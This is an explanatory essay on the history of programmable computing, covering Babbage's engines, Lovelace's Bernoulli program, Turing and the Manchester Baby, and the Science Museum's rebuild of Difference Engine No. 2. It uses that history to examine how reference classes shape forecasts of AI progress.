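# From Babbage to working AI: where computing began, how long the path took, and what forecasters can learn from it

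## What began in the nineteenth century, and where does the path end?

Programmable computing began in the 1830s, when the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that would have taken its instructions from punched cards. Babbage never built it. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing set out a theory of computing. Engineers at the University of Manchester ran the first program from a computer's own electronic memory in 1948. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which answers questions, drafts text and writes code on request. Ordinary people have used artificial intelligence (AI) for a wide range of tasks since about then. ChatGPT came 185 years after Babbage's design.

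People who forecast AI draw opposite lessons from that figure. Some take it to mean that the field moves slowly and that the next big advances are a long way off. Others reply that nobody had a usable machine for most of those years, so they hardly count. Much of the disagreement comes from where each side puts the start and end of the path.

### Calculators, computers, universal machines and AI

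The word "computer" used to mean a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, many thousands of clerks once did by hand the calculations that electronic machines do now, and people began calling the machines "computers" only around 1950.

A calculator does a fixed kind of arithmetic. Babbage's earlier machine, the Difference Engine, was a calculator designed to tabulate polynomials (sums of powers of a number, such as x² + 3x + 2) by repeated addition. A programmable computer carries out whatever sequence of operations its user supplies, and can choose its next step based on earlier results. Babbage's Analytical Engine would have been one. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. Operators of ENIAC, an American electronic machine of 1945, had to reset plugs and switches for each new job because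 it did not store its programs this way.

A universal machine can carry out any computation that another machine can, given a description of that machine and enough memory. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), Turing proved that such a machine is possible. *Computable Numbers and the Turing Machine, 1936*, from The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, explains that beyond a modest level of complexity, machines need only more storage to do harder tasks, not a more complicated design. An ordinary laptop is a universal machine, up to the limit of its memory.

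"AI system" is a looser term than any of these. It describes what software does, and that software can run on any sufficiently powerful computer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first working AI program was a draughts player written by Christopher Strachey, a schoolteacher and amateur programmer. It could play a complete game by the summer of 1952, but it was not what people would now call a general assistant.

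"Working AI" is a much higher standard. It means software that handles a wide range of language and reasoning tasks well enough for ordinary use. The release of ChatGPT makes 2022 a reasonable date for it, though there was no sharp starting point. Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), published six days after ChatGPT, lists many AI systems already in use, including software that completed emails, translated web pages and sorted phone photos, though most of these systems did only one job each.

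Artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, is even more demanding. Authors define it differently and there is no agreed test for whether it has been achieved, which is one reason forecasts of AGI are hard to compare.

### What a date marks

A date in this history can mark an idea, a design, a working example or a product. An idea shows that something is possible in principle. A design sets out the parts and how they fit together. A working example runs, even if only in a laboratory, and a product can be bought or used by people outside the laboratory.

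The Manchester machine of 1948, which its builders nicknamed the Baby, shows the difference between a working example and a product. Its first program had seventeen instructions. It started at 11 in the morning on 21 June and took 52 minutes to reach the right answer, according to the University of Manchester's *How a 70-year-old ‘Baby’ changed the face of modern computing* (2018). The engineers built the machine to test a new kind of memory tube, not to be useful, according to the Centre for Computing History's *The Manchester Baby, the world's first stored program computer*. The product came in February 1951, when the first Ferranti Mark I, a much larger machine based on the Baby, went into service at the university. Ferranti sold about ten. A history of computers could fairly start the modern era in either 1948 or 1951, a difference of less than three years.

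Babbage's design is harder to date, because he kept changing it. The Computer History Museum's *A Brief History* says he conceived the machine in 1834. Robinson (2015), in *The Analytical Engine*, dates the decision to use punched cards to 1836, the best-known version (Plan 25) to August 1840, and a thorough mechanical simplification (Plan 28) to between 1843 and 1847. Babbage never worked out the highest levels of the design, and he left only a few informal lists in his notebooks that come close to a set of instructions for users. The usual date of 1837 comes from a paper describing the engine, which the Centre for Computing History's *Charles Babbage publishes a paper describing the Analytical Engine* places in December of that year. That date is a convention, but moving it three years either way changes the 185-year total by less than two per cent.

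### The milestones and the gaps between them

| Year | Milestone | What it was | Years since previous row | Years before 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1837 | Babbage's paper on the Analytical Engine | Design for a programmable computer | – | 185 |
| 1843 | Ada Lovelace's Notes on the engine | Published programs for a machine that did not exist | 6 | 179 |
| 1936 | Turing's paper on computable numbers | Idea of a universal machine | 93 | 86 |
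| 1948 | The Manchester Baby's first run | Working stored-program computer | 12 | 74 |
| 1950 | Turing's paper on machine intelligence | Idea of a test for thinking machines | 2 | 72 |
| 1956 | Dartmouth workshop | Start of AI as a named research field | 6 | 66 |
| 2012 | AlexNet wins an image-recognition contest | Working example of AI at one task | 56 | 10 |
| 2022 | Release of ChatGPT | Working AI as a product | 10 | 0 |

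Ada Lovelace, a mathematician and friend of Babbage, translated an Italian engineer's article on the Analytical Engine and added notes three times as long as the article. Her notes contain the first published step-by-step procedures of the kind now called programs. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator, exchanging typed messages, tries to tell a machine from a person. The Dartmouth workshop was a summer meeting of researchers at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. AlexNet was a neural network, a program that learns from examples, built to name the objects in photographs.

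How long the computer took to arrive depends on the starting point. The Baby came 111 years after Babbage's paper, which described the first design for a programmable machine, but only 12 years after Turing's 1936 paper, which set out the theory behind the modern computer. For AI, the answer also depends on the endpoint. Turing's 1950 paper preceded ChatGPT by 72 years and Strachey's draughts program by two.

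The start date of AI is no more certain. Turing was already discussing machine intelligence with colleagues at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and circulated a typed report on it that is now lost. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that Turing's 1948 paper, *Intelligent Machinery*, was not published until 1970. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop gives 66 years instead of 72.

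Two accounts of AI's history begin about a century apart, which affects whether its development sounds slow or fast. The University of Adelaide's *How did AI develop?* (2022) dates the earliest research into thinking machines to the late 1830s and Babbage's engine. That is a generous reading, since Babbage set out to remove errors from printed mathematical tables. The World Economic Forum (2024) starts with the first digital computers of the 1940s and describes AI as having come a long way in "a relatively short space of time".

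The same thing happens on a much smaller scale in an Our World in Data chart of how AI systems improved on standard tests until they passed human scores. Handwriting and speech recognition took more than a decade to approach human scores, while some later skills took only a few years. According to a footnote, this difference is weak evidence that progress sped up, because researchers chose when to begin comparing machines with people. If they had begun testing language understanding much earlier, progress on it would look much slower.

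Any choice of endpoints leaves a 93-year gap in the table between Lovelace's Notes and Turing's theory. That gap is half of the 185 years, and the two opposed arguments are largely about how to interpret it.

### How an interval becomes a forecast

We can use a past interval to make a forecast only if we treat it as an example of what usually happens. Forecasters have four terms for this, and a household example illustrates them all.

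Suppose a builder promises to fit a kitchen in four weeks. The plan looks sound, since the cupboards are in the garage and the plumber is free. The householder asks ten neighbours how long their kitchens took, and only two were ready within four weeks. Those ten kitchens are the reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to help predict it. Two in ten is the base rate, meaning how often (or, in other problems, how fast) something happened in the reference class. The outside view is a forecast from the record of similar cases, which here puts the builder's chances at about 20 per cent. The inside view is a forecast from studying the builder's plan and judging whether each step will go well.

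The weak point is deciding which cases are "similar". Suppose six of the ten neighbours live in old houses with bad pipes, all six of their kitchens ran late, and the householder's own house is new. If the householder leaves those six out, four kitchens remain, two of which were on time. The base rate rises from 20 per cent to 50 per cent, though nothing about the householder's kitchen has changed. Four cases are also too few to give a reliable percentage.

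### Two arguments from the same history

The argument for slow progress uses computing's past as the reference class. It took almost two centuries to get from the first design of a computer to working AI, and several of the steps took decades, including some that look small in hindsight. The remaining steps, whether to AGI or to the spread of AI through the economy, are at least as hard, so further advances will probably be slow too. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that future steps will resemble past ones.

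Quality Digest, a trade magazine, has published a more modest version, in which major technologies can take about half a century to get from the first laboratory drawings into society. Its main example is the computer, from Turing's paper in 1936 to 1982, when *Time* magazine named it "Machine of the Year". The magazine puts the first general-purpose machine in 1945, so invention took 9 years and adoption took another 37. The example is therefore better evidence of how long AI might take to change ordinary workplaces than of when more capable AI will exist.

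The opposing argument is that the count should start late, because a year without success is evidence of difficulty only if people were trying that year and had tools that gave them a chance. For most of the nineteenth century and the early twentieth, neither was true. The Computer History Museum finds no continuous line of development from Babbage to the present. The movement to automate computation largely died with him in 1871, and the pioneers of electronics reinvented many of his principles, mostly without knowing his work. The lack of computers also held back AI. According to an article at Scroll.in, an Indian news site, there was little anyone without access to computers could do before 1956 to advance the idea of a thinking machine, unless they were an exceptional thinker like Turing.

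Researchers have been answering the complaint behind the slow argument for some time. The Foresight Institute's *A brief history of AI* responds to its bluntest form: "you've been working on this so long, why don't you have it yet?" Part of its reply is that cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and communication in animals and machines, produced useful results and then collapsed because of personal quarrels and political disfavour. The years lost that way are weak evidence of how hard the problem is, but they are some evidence of how research goes, so a forecaster who expects more quarrels and political trouble could reasonably include them in a forecast.

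The late-start argument seems clearly the better explanation for the 93-year gap. Babbage's idea was never quite forgotten (the codebreakers at Bletchley Park sometimes discussed it over meals), but remembering his machine was far from trying to build it. The years after 1950 fit the argument less well, because researchers had computers by then and many were trying hard, yet working AI still took 72 years.

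Not all of those 72 years should count if the early machines were inadequate, and Turing's own figures suggest they were. In his 1950 paper, he gives the storage capacity of the Manchester computer of the day as about 165,000 binary digits. The machine he imagined doing well in his imitation game had about a billion, roughly 6,000 times as much. By that measure, even 1950 is too early a starting date.

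## What did Babbage and Lovelace design?

Astronomers and navigators of Babbage's day looked up logarithms, sines and the positions of the Moon in printed tables that people had calculated by hand. The tables contained mistakes, and so did the lists of corrections. In *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* (1864), Babbage describes a check of Taylor's 1792 logarithm tables that found nineteen errors. The *Nautical Almanac* for 1832 listed them. The next year's edition corrected a mistake in that list, but the correction introduced a new error bigger than any of the original nineteen.

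Gaspard de Prony had already organised this kind of work in France, where the government wanted enormous new tables to promote the decimal system. According to Menabrea, the Italian engineer whose article on the Analytical Engine Lovelace translated, de Prony divided the job between three groups. Mathematicians put the formulas into a convenient form, a second group calculated values at chosen intervals, and about eighty people filled in the values between by addition and subtraction, the only arithmetic most of them knew. Babbage thought a machine could do the third group's work.

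Steam engines had already mechanised much physical work. In 1821 Babbage and his friend John Herschel were comparing two sets of hand calculations for the Astronomical Society. They kept finding discrepancies, and Babbage wished aloud that the calculations had been "executed by steam". In *Automatic Computation*, Swade thinks the remark was about the supply of calculations as well as their accuracy, because factories produce goods in quantity.

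Four of Babbage's five papers of 1822 are about the new mathematics a machine might make possible. Only the other, an open letter written to win support, emphasizes errors in tables. Most histories nevertheless treat removing errors as his lifelong aim, a story Swade traces to Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer who toured the industrial cities of northern England with talks on the engines in 1834. Lardner's hosts thought the subject too hard for a general audience, so he played down the mathematics, emphasized the errors, and then published the lectures. Swade's account also helps explain why Babbage went on to design a second kind of machine, since the first would have been enough for someone who only wanted correct tables.

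### Squares by addition

The Difference Engine used the method of differences, the same method de Prony's eighty workers had used. The square numbers show how it works.

| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference | Working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | By hand |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | | By hand |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 | By hand |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 2 | 5 + 2 = 7, then 9 + 7 = 16 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 2 | 7 + 2 = 9, then 16 + 9 = 25 |

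Each first difference is a square minus the one before it, and each second difference is a first difference minus the one before it. The second differences are always 2, so someone who has worked out the first three rows can produce the rest without multiplying. The last column shows the two additions that produce each new row.

The same method works for any polynomial. If the highest power is m, the m-th differences are constant, so m + 1 columns are enough. Cubes need four columns, because their third differences are always 6. Logarithms and sines are not polynomials, but a polynomial can approximate them closely over a short range. The table-maker starts again with a new polynomial before the error grows too large.

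To mechanise this, Babbage gave the squares and each set of differences their own column of toothed wheels, one wheel per digit, and geared the columns so that each could add its number to the next. Menabrea explains the mechanism with three imaginary dials, set to 2, 5 and 9. A hammer on the first dial strikes twice and moves the second dial from 5 to 7. A hammer on the second dial then strikes seven times and moves the third from 9 to 16. The first dial stays at 2. Repeating the cycle gives 25, 36 and so on.

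Babbage had a small model working by 1822. The full Difference Engine No. 1 would have had about 25,000 parts and handled polynomials up to the sixth power, with results to sixteen digits. His engineer, Joseph Clement, assembled about a seventh of the calculating section before work stopped in 1833, and that piece still runs. In the late 1840s Babbage designed Difference Engine No. 2, which needed only 8,000 parts and gave results to 31 digits. The Science Museum in London finished building it in 2002.

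These were still adding machines. Lovelace points out in *Notes by the Translator* that a person had to work out the starting differences by another method before the Difference Engine could run, and that it could multiply or divide only if a mathematician had found a way to reduce the problem to additions.

### From the Difference Engine to the Analytical Engine

Rojas (2023), in *How Charles Babbage Invented the Computer*, describes the idea that led Babbage further. If the machine could feed its result back into the last difference column, it could compute functions that are not polynomials. Babbage called this a machine that eats its own tail. A toy version needs only two columns. The result column starts at 1, and the machine copies the result into the difference column before every addition. This produces 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, a series that no polynomial can match indefinitely.

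The Analytical Engine probably grew out of the Difference Engine, although Lovelace said the ideas behind it arose independently. Babbage wrote that arranging the Difference Engine's columns in a circle around large central wheels gave him his first glimpse of the new machine, and his early drawings of the Analytical Engine have the same circular layout.

### The store, the mill and the barrels

In the Difference Engine, every column both held a number and added. This was expensive because each column needed its own mechanism for carrying tens. For the Analytical Engine, Babbage separated the two jobs. The store held numbers on plain columns of wheels, and the mill did the arithmetic. Modern computers separate memory and processor in the same way. The store's planned size varied from draft to draft, but by 1864 Babbage wanted a thousand columns of fifty digits each.

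Carrying was the hardest part of the mill to design. Adding 1 to 999,999 changes every digit, and in a simple mechanism each wheel has to wait for the one before it. Babbage drew twenty or thirty versions of this mechanism, then gave up on carrying one digit at a time. He replaced it with what he called anticipating carriage, which made all the carries at once, including those caused by other carries. An addition then took nine units of time for the digits and one for the carrying, however long the numbers were. His chief assistant admitted years later that on the day Babbage went off to work this out, he thought Babbage was losing his mind.

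Even one arithmetical operation involves many small movements, such as engaging a gear, turning a column and releasing it again. Babbage controlled these with barrels, rotating drums studded with pins that moved levers, like the drum in a musical box. In his earliest designs a barrel also held the overall plan of the calculation, so changing the problem meant moving the pins. Around June 1836 he moved the plan to punched cards and kept the barrels for the small steps. Computer engineers now call this control of the small steps microprogramming.

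The cards came from weaving. In Joseph Marie Jacquard's loom, a pasteboard card presses against a bundle of rods connected to the threads. The card pushes the rods and moves their threads, except where a hole lets a rod pass through and stay in place. A chain of cards produces a whole pattern, which can be very detailed if the chain is long. Lovelace mentions a woven portrait of Jacquard that took 24,000 cards. Babbage noted that a manufacturer could weave the same pattern in new colours by changing the threads and keeping the cards. In the same way, one set of cards for a formula would work for any numbers a user put into it.

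The engine had separate streams of cards for separate jobs:

- Operation cards set the mill to add, subtract, multiply or divide.
- Variable cards selected a column in the store and sent its number to the mill, or brought a result back.
- Number cards held constants and entries from tables. According to John Walker's Fourmilab site on the engine, each needed a column of holes for every one of its fifty digits, plus one for the sign.

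Swade also mentions combinatorial cards, which controlled repetition. The kinds of card differed so much in size that giving each its own reader saved a lot of machinery.

Babbage liked to describe what would happen if a calculation needed the logarithm of a number, say 2303, from a table. The engine would ring a bell, stop and display the number. An attendant would fetch the card for 2303 from a drawer. The engine would subtract the number on the card from 2303 and carry on if the answer was zero. Otherwise, it would ring a louder bell and display the words "Wrong tabular number". Babbage suspected that nobody would use this arrangement, because the engine could probably calculate the logarithm faster than a person could find the card.

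### One addition and one multiplication

*Unconventional Universal Computation in Babbage's Analytical Engine* (Rojas, 2024) describes the cards Babbage would have needed to add 345, stored in column 1 of the store, to 120, in column 2, and put the answer in column 3.

| Operation card | Variable cards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Column 1 to mill | The mill receives 345 and column 1 turns back to 0 |
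| | Column 2 to mill | The mill receives 120 and column 2 turns back to 0 |
| | Mill to column 3 | Column 3 turns to 465 |

The engine read a number by turning its wheels back to zero, which erased it. To keep a number such as 345, the programmer had to send it to a spare column at the same time and fetch it back later. The spare column's wheels turned the opposite way, so each digit arrived as its complement, the amount needed to make ten. This turned 345 into 765, and sending 765 back through the same gears restored 345. Rojas could not establish how Babbage meant the machine to determine how many variable cards belonged to each operation.

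Multiplication took more steps but still needed only one operation card. To multiply 32 by 16, the mill would first make a table of the multiples of 32 by each digit from 1 to 9:

| ×1 | ×2 | ×3 | ×4 | ×5 | ×6 | ×7 | ×8 | ×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 96 | 128 | 160 | 192 | 224 | 256 | 288 |

To multiply 32 by 16, the mill would start with the last digit of 16 and add 6 × 32, or 192, to an empty column. For the other digit, 1, it would shift 32 one place to make 320 and add that, giving 512. In the 1839 drawings, the table of multiples moved up a place for the second addition. Babbage later moved the running total down instead, which gave the same answer with less machinery.

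The mill would divide by repeated subtraction. To divide 512 by 32, it would first subtract 320, leaving 192. Subtracting 320 again would give a negative number, so the mill would add 320 back and record a 1 in the tens place. It could then subtract 32 six times before the result went negative again, giving a 6 in the ones place and an answer of 16.

Babbage claimed in 1864 that in one minute the engine would do sixty additions or multiply two fifty-digit numbers. Rojas considers these figures optimistic compared with the estimates Babbage wrote in the margins of his drafts. Menabrea, describing the 1840 design, had put the time for multiplying two twenty-digit numbers at up to three minutes.

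### Branching and loops

Division already requires the machine to do one thing if a result is negative and another if it is not. Babbage let programs do the same. The wheels cannot show a minus sign, so when the mill subtracts 511 from 423, they turn to a long row of nines ending in 912, and a carry runs off the top of the column. That carry moves an arm, which can set off any change the programmer has arranged, including a move to a different set of cards.

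This answered an objection Babbage met in Turin in 1840, when he explained the engine to a group of Italian scientists. One of them, Professor Mossotti, accepted that a machine could do arithmetic and algebra, but he could not see how it would choose between two courses when nobody could know the right one until the calculation was under way. Babbage replied with the example of finding the roots of an equation, such as x² − 2000 = 0. The left side is positive when x is 1,000, still positive when x is 100, and negative when x is 10, so the root (about 44.7) has two digits before the decimal point. The person preparing the cards does not need to know in advance how many tries this will take, because the engine keeps using the same cards until the sign changes.

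The engine reused cards by reversing the prism that carried them, a process Babbage called backing. Menabrea gives the example of raising a number to a power, which needs only one multiplication card, whatever the power. To find 2⁵, the programmer sets a counter to 4. The mill starts with 2 and repeatedly multiplies by 2, and the counter drops by 1 each time. When the counter reaches zero, the column holds 32 and the engine moves on.

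Lovelace called a repeated group of operations a cycle and noticed that cycles could contain other cycles. Programmers now call these loops and nested loops. She also worked out how much card-punching cycles would save. Eliminating nine unknowns from ten equations takes 330 repetitions of the same group (two multiplications and a subtraction), and three operation cards could cover all of them.

It is less clear whether the engine could also skip forwards. The historian Allan Bromley, who in the 1980s became the first to decipher the drawings, found nothing that ruled out a forward jump or explicitly allowed one. Babbage's memoir mentions means for "backing or advancing" the operation cards to any extent, so he evidently wanted both, whether or not he ever drew the mechanism. Rojas points out that the lack of a forward jump would hardly matter, because a programmer could join the ends of each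 string of cards into a loop and reach a later card by going backwards far enough.

### A design that kept changing

"The Analytical Engine" is a name for a series of drawings. Rojas dates their start to 1833, when Babbage decided to build a more general machine, and follows them until shortly before Babbage's death in 1871.

| Drawing | Date | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 10 | December 1835 | Store and mill arranged around one large central wheel |
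| Plan 13 | March 1837 | Two mirror-image mills, with barrels and card readers |
| Plan 21 | November 1839 | A straight toothed rack serves the store, while the mill keeps its central wheel |
| Plan 25 | August 1840 | The version Babbage sent to be engraved |
| Plan 26 | After 1840 | Straight racks replace the central wheel altogether |
| Plans 28 and 28a | By 1846 | Columns rise and fall to meet the racks, which removes many gears |
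| General Plan | October 1866 | A demonstration model small enough for a table |

Most of the changes made the machine simpler. Plan 25 would have stood about fifteen feet high, with a mill six feet across and a store running ten to twenty feet to one side. The 1866 model measured 43 inches by 62. It again had two mills, like Plan 13, but the drawing shows no card reader, so a user would probably have selected the numbers and started each operation by hand.

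After six months of drawing, Babbage wrote to the Belgian scientist Adolphe Quetelet that he had overcome the greatest difficulties and would complete the plans in a few months. He was still revising them three decades later. Bromley thought Babbage became obsessed with speed and efficiency and spent too long on details instead of settling the whole design.

The programmer's side of the machine changed much less. Babbage wrote his last programs around 1840 and never revised the instructions to suit the later plans. Accounts of what the Analytical Engine could compute therefore usually refer to the design of about 1837 to 1840, while accounts of how simple it had become refer to a later design. The 185-year count starts in 1837, when Babbage had a fairly complete idea of how a computer should work, but no builder had a finished set of drawings then or later.

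### In what sense was it universal?

Babbage's instructions lacked indirect addressing, which is now a standard feature. A variable card could name a fixed column, such as column 7, but not "the column whose number is currently in column 12". Programmers use indirect addressing to work through lists and tables, where the position of the next item depends on the calculation so far.

Rojas showed in 2024 that a programmer could have got round this with the instructions Babbage did have. Suppose the program needs the item whose position is stored in column C, and C holds 3. The cards subtract 1 from C and test for zero. If the result isn't zero, the program moves on to the next set of cards, which does the same. The third subtraction gives zero, and the cards at that point copy column 3 to a fixed place where the rest of the program can use it. A list of a hundred items needs a hundred of these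 tests. The program also stores a number that identifies the point it came from, and uses the same method to return there.

With indirect addressing, the engine could simulate a Turing machine, the imaginary device in Turing's 1936 paper that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. Columns of the store would serve as squares of the tape, and C would hold the position of the square in use. Since a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step calculation, the engine could too, as long as the calculation fitted in its store.

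That last condition is why Rojas claims only a Turing machine with a finite tape, since Turing's had as much tape as it needed. The Analytical Engine would have been universal in the same qualified sense as a laptop, though with room for a thousand numbers instead of billions. It would also have been very slow at this kind of work. At Babbage's hoped-for speed of sixty subtractions a minute, fetching the hundredth item in a list would have taken more than a minute and a half. Rojas says the result has no practical implications.

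Babbage argued that a finite engine could handle any amount of arithmetic and algebra. He wrote that he could not build an engine of unlimited size, but he could run one for an unlimited time. A fifty-digit engine could multiply hundred-digit numbers by splitting each into two halves and doing four multiplications instead of one. If the store filled up, the engine could punch numbers onto cards and read them back later. Babbage did not prove that one machine could imitate every other, and he had no theory of computation in which to state such a claim.

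If Rojas is right that the instructions Babbage was using by 1840 were enough for general-purpose computing, then people spent little of the next century searching for missing logical parts, because Babbage had already worked them out. He had not turned them into a machine, and few people understood what he had done.

### Menabrea's paper and Lovelace's Notes

Babbage published very little about the engine, and his 1837 description stayed in manuscript for more than a century. The first full account in print came out of the Turin meetings. Luigi Menabrea, then a young military engineer and later prime minister of Italy, wrote it and published it in French in October 1842.

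Menabrea said little about the mechanism and explained how a calculation could become a sequence of cards. His main example was a pair of equations with two unknowns, whose solution he set out in a table of eleven operations. He expected the engine to calculate accurately, save time, and free mathematicians from routine work. He also understood how much it depended on the person preparing the cards. The engine could reproduce any reasoning that someone had defined precisely, and people would normally interpret the results.

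Babbage suggested that Lovelace add notes to her 1843 translation, and she wrote seven, lettered A to G. In them she compared the two engines, explained the store and the different cards, developed the idea of cycles, and ended with a long worked program. She also gave some practical advice, such as choosing the order of steps that takes the least time, since a calculation can usually be done in more than one order.

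Her most far-reaching idea, in Note A, was that the engine "might act upon other things besides number" if the relations between those things could be expressed in a form its mechanism could handle. For example, she wrote that if someone could express the relations between pitches in harmony and composition in that way, the engine might compose music of any length or complexity. She said she did not know whether Babbage had ever thought of the machine like this.

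That idea was an advance on describing the engine as a powerful calculator, and it is how computers now handle text, sound and pictures. But Lovelace's "if" was a demanding condition, and she offered no scheme for representing notes as numbers and no rules of composition. She also warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine and wrote that it could not originate anything, a claim Turing later disputed.

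Her worked program was for the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that turns up in formulas for adding powers of whole numbers. She chose it to show off the engine and admitted that there were simpler ways to compute them. Her formula gives each number in terms of the earlier ones:

0 = −½ × (2n − 1)/(2n + 1) + A₁B₁ + A₃B₃ + … + B₂ₙ₋₁

The B's are the Bernoulli numbers as she labelled them, and the A's are multipliers that depend only on n. When n is 1, the formula reduces to 0 = −1/6 + B₁, so B₁ is 1/6. When n is 2, A₁ is 2, and substituting 1/6 for B₁ gives 0 = −3/10 + 2 × 1/6 + B₃, so B₃ is −1/30. The formula gives each later number from the earlier ones in the same way.

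Lovelace's table shows each operation in the engine's calculation of B₇, the columns it uses and what every column holds afterwards. At certain points a subtraction tests whether the calculation is complete. If it is not, the engine performs operations 13 to 23, repeating them as often as necessary. Twenty-five operation cards are therefore enough to calculate any number in the sequence. The printed table has a mistake in operation 4, which divides 2n + 1 by 2n − 1 instead of the other way round. Nobody could find it by running the program, because there was no machine to run it on.

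### Who wrote the first program?

Babbage was writing programs for the engine several years before Lovelace published hers, which is the main problem with calling her the first computer programmer, as many popular accounts do. The usual count is 26 programs, written between 1836 and 1840, though Rojas has also counted 27 fragments and in one paper extends the period to 1841. None appeared in print at the time.

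The first in Babbage's numbered series has the date 4 August 1837. In *The first computer program*, Rojas (2023) reconstructs it line by line. It solves two equations:

ax + by + c = 0

a′x + b′y + c′ = 0

Babbage put the six coefficients in six columns of the store and calculated x = (bc′ − b′c)/(b′a − ba′) with four multiplications, two subtractions and one division. For 2x + y − 7 = 0 and x + 3y − 11 = 0, the numerator is 10 and the denominator is 5, so x is 2. A second table in the same document continues to y in six more steps, three of which only restore coefficients that the engine had erased by reading them. Babbage did not include a check for division by zero.

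Babbage kept returning to simultaneous equations. The Science Museum holds another of his programs for them, *Successive reduction of simultaneous equations*, from June 1838. Menabrea's 1842 example was also a pair of equations, set out in a table of eleven operations, so even the claim that Lovelace published the first program depends on excluding that table. One could reasonably exclude it because her program is far more elaborate, with a test and a repeated group of steps, but that depends on how one defines a program.

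Who wrote the Bernoulli program is harder to settle. Rojas thinks Babbage probably did, based on a passage in Babbage's memoir. It says that Lovelace chose the examples and did the algebra for all of them except the Bernoulli numbers, which Babbage had offered to do to save her trouble. She sent his algebra back after finding "a grave mistake". Babbage wrote this two decades later, and the passage is about the algebra. He could have supplied the formula while Lovelace turned it into a table of operations, a separate job that people now call programming.

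Misa (2022) argues that the archival evidence points to Lovelace as the author of the step-by-step method. He was replying to the historian Herbert Bruderer, who had called her fame unjust in *Was Ada Lovelace Actually the First Programmer?* and cited Bromley and Swade in support. Misa answers that Bromley dismissed her partly because he thought her mathematics was weak, and that later research on her letters to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan has undermined that judgement. He agrees with Bruderer that "first programmer" is an unhelpful label, since nobody spoke of programming a computer until many decades later.

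Going by dates alone, Babbage wrote the first known programs, and Rojas is right that none of those published in 1843 can count as the first. Lovelace's contribution was still significant. Misa's account of the Bernoulli table fits Babbage's own recollection better than Rojas's does, and the suggestion about symbols other than numbers seems to have been Lovelace's own. Her Notes were also published, while Babbage's programs stayed among his papers, where no one else could learn from them how to use such a machine.

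## Why was no general-purpose computer built for a century?

Babbage made only test pieces of the Analytical Engine, and Rojas finds no serious effort in the nineteenth century to build the full machine. Most of the evidence about why Babbage's machines failed comes from the Difference Engine, which the British government paid for.

Historians and engineers have offered four explanations for the long gap: Victorian workshops could not make the parts accurately enough, Babbage lacked money and managed the work badly, too few people needed such a machine, or nobody had a fast enough switch. We can test each one. If precision was the obstacle, a machine with parts no better than Clement's should jam. If money and management were the problem, work should have stopped while the workshop was still making accurate parts. If demand was weak, working calculating engines should have found few buyers.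 If a computer needs fast switches, one made from slower parts should not have done useful work.

### Nineteen years and £17,000

Babbage started building the Difference Engine in July 1823 and expected to finish in a few years. His memoir (Standard Ebooks edition) puts the cost by October 1827 at £3,475. He was ill and in mourning by then, and his doctors told him to travel. He left drawings behind, arranged for his bank to advance another £1,000, and answered questions about the mechanism by post.

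The project collapsed in 1833, when Clement stopped work and dismissed his men after a dispute over payment, particularly the cost of moving the workshop next to Babbage's house. Swade notes that the two sides never resolved it. By the custom of the trade, an engineer kept the special tools he had made for a job, even if the customer had paid for them, so Babbage lost both his toolmaker and the tools. About half of the 25,000 parts had been made by then, according to Times Higher Education's *The building of a time machine*.

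The government formally gave up on the Difference Engine in 1842, after spending about £17,000. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, had advised ministers that the machine was "worthless". Babbage had also made the decision easier by moving on to the Analytical Engine, so ministers could reasonably wonder why they were paying for a machine its inventor had left behind.

Rojas blames Babbage more than Clement. He thinks the machine stayed unfinished mainly because Babbage kept improving it and never settled on a final set of drawings. The two accounts are compatible. The quarrel stopped the work, but only after ten years, and Clement might have finished by then if Babbage had settled on a design.

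Babbage's son Henry believed that when the government gave up, another £500 would have completed the calculating section. His estimate looks optimistic. If £17,000 bought about 12,500 parts, the average part cost £1.36, and £500 would have paid for fewer than 400 more. This comparison is a little unfair to Henry, because the £17,000 also covered drawings and tools, and his estimate excluded the printer. Nobody could test it later, because Clement's nephew melted down the leftover pieces.

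The finished section worked, and still does. So the project stopped while the parts were good, as the second explanation predicts.

### Could Victorian workshops make the parts?

For much of the twentieth century, the usual view was that Babbage's engines could not have been built in his time. In 1985 the Science Museum in London set out to test this by building Difference Engine No. 2, Babbage's later and simpler design. According to the Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel*, the builders wanted to know whether Babbage could have built it and whether it would have worked.

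Babbage had left twenty large drawings that showed every mechanism but not the materials, the finish, or how precise each part had to be. The museum's team made new drawings for every part. They used modern machine tools but held the parts to the precision Babbage could have had. They set that standard by measuring Clement's surviving pieces, in which copies of the same part matched to within about two thousandths of an inch.

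Even so, the team took four years to build a small trial section that they had expected to finish in one. They corrected minor errors in the drawings. The handle would also have been too hard to turn, so they added gearing that let four easier turns replace each hard one. The Science Museum Group's *Difference Engine No.2* dates the main part's completion to June 1991, and the printer followed in 2002. Swade (2023) reports in *Babbage Engine* that the complete machine "works as Babbage intended".

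According to a Tech Monitor report from the opening of the 1991 exhibition, the project had taken five years and cost £750,000, of which computer companies paid two-thirds. The museum presented the machine as proof that Babbage had failed for political, social and financial reasons, not technological ones.

That is right about precision, at least for the simpler machine. It is less clearly right about technology more broadly, because a workshop has to make parts cheaply and in quantity as well as accurately. Robinson (2026) describes this problem for gear wheels in *Framework of The Analytical Engine* and two related articles. Joseph Whitworth, who had worked for Clement, patented a machine in 1835 that cut all the teeth of a wheel in one continuous operation. But it could only cut spiral gears, and the Analytical Engine needed straight teeth. Until an inventor patented a machine for straight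 teeth in 1889, workers had to cut them one by one.

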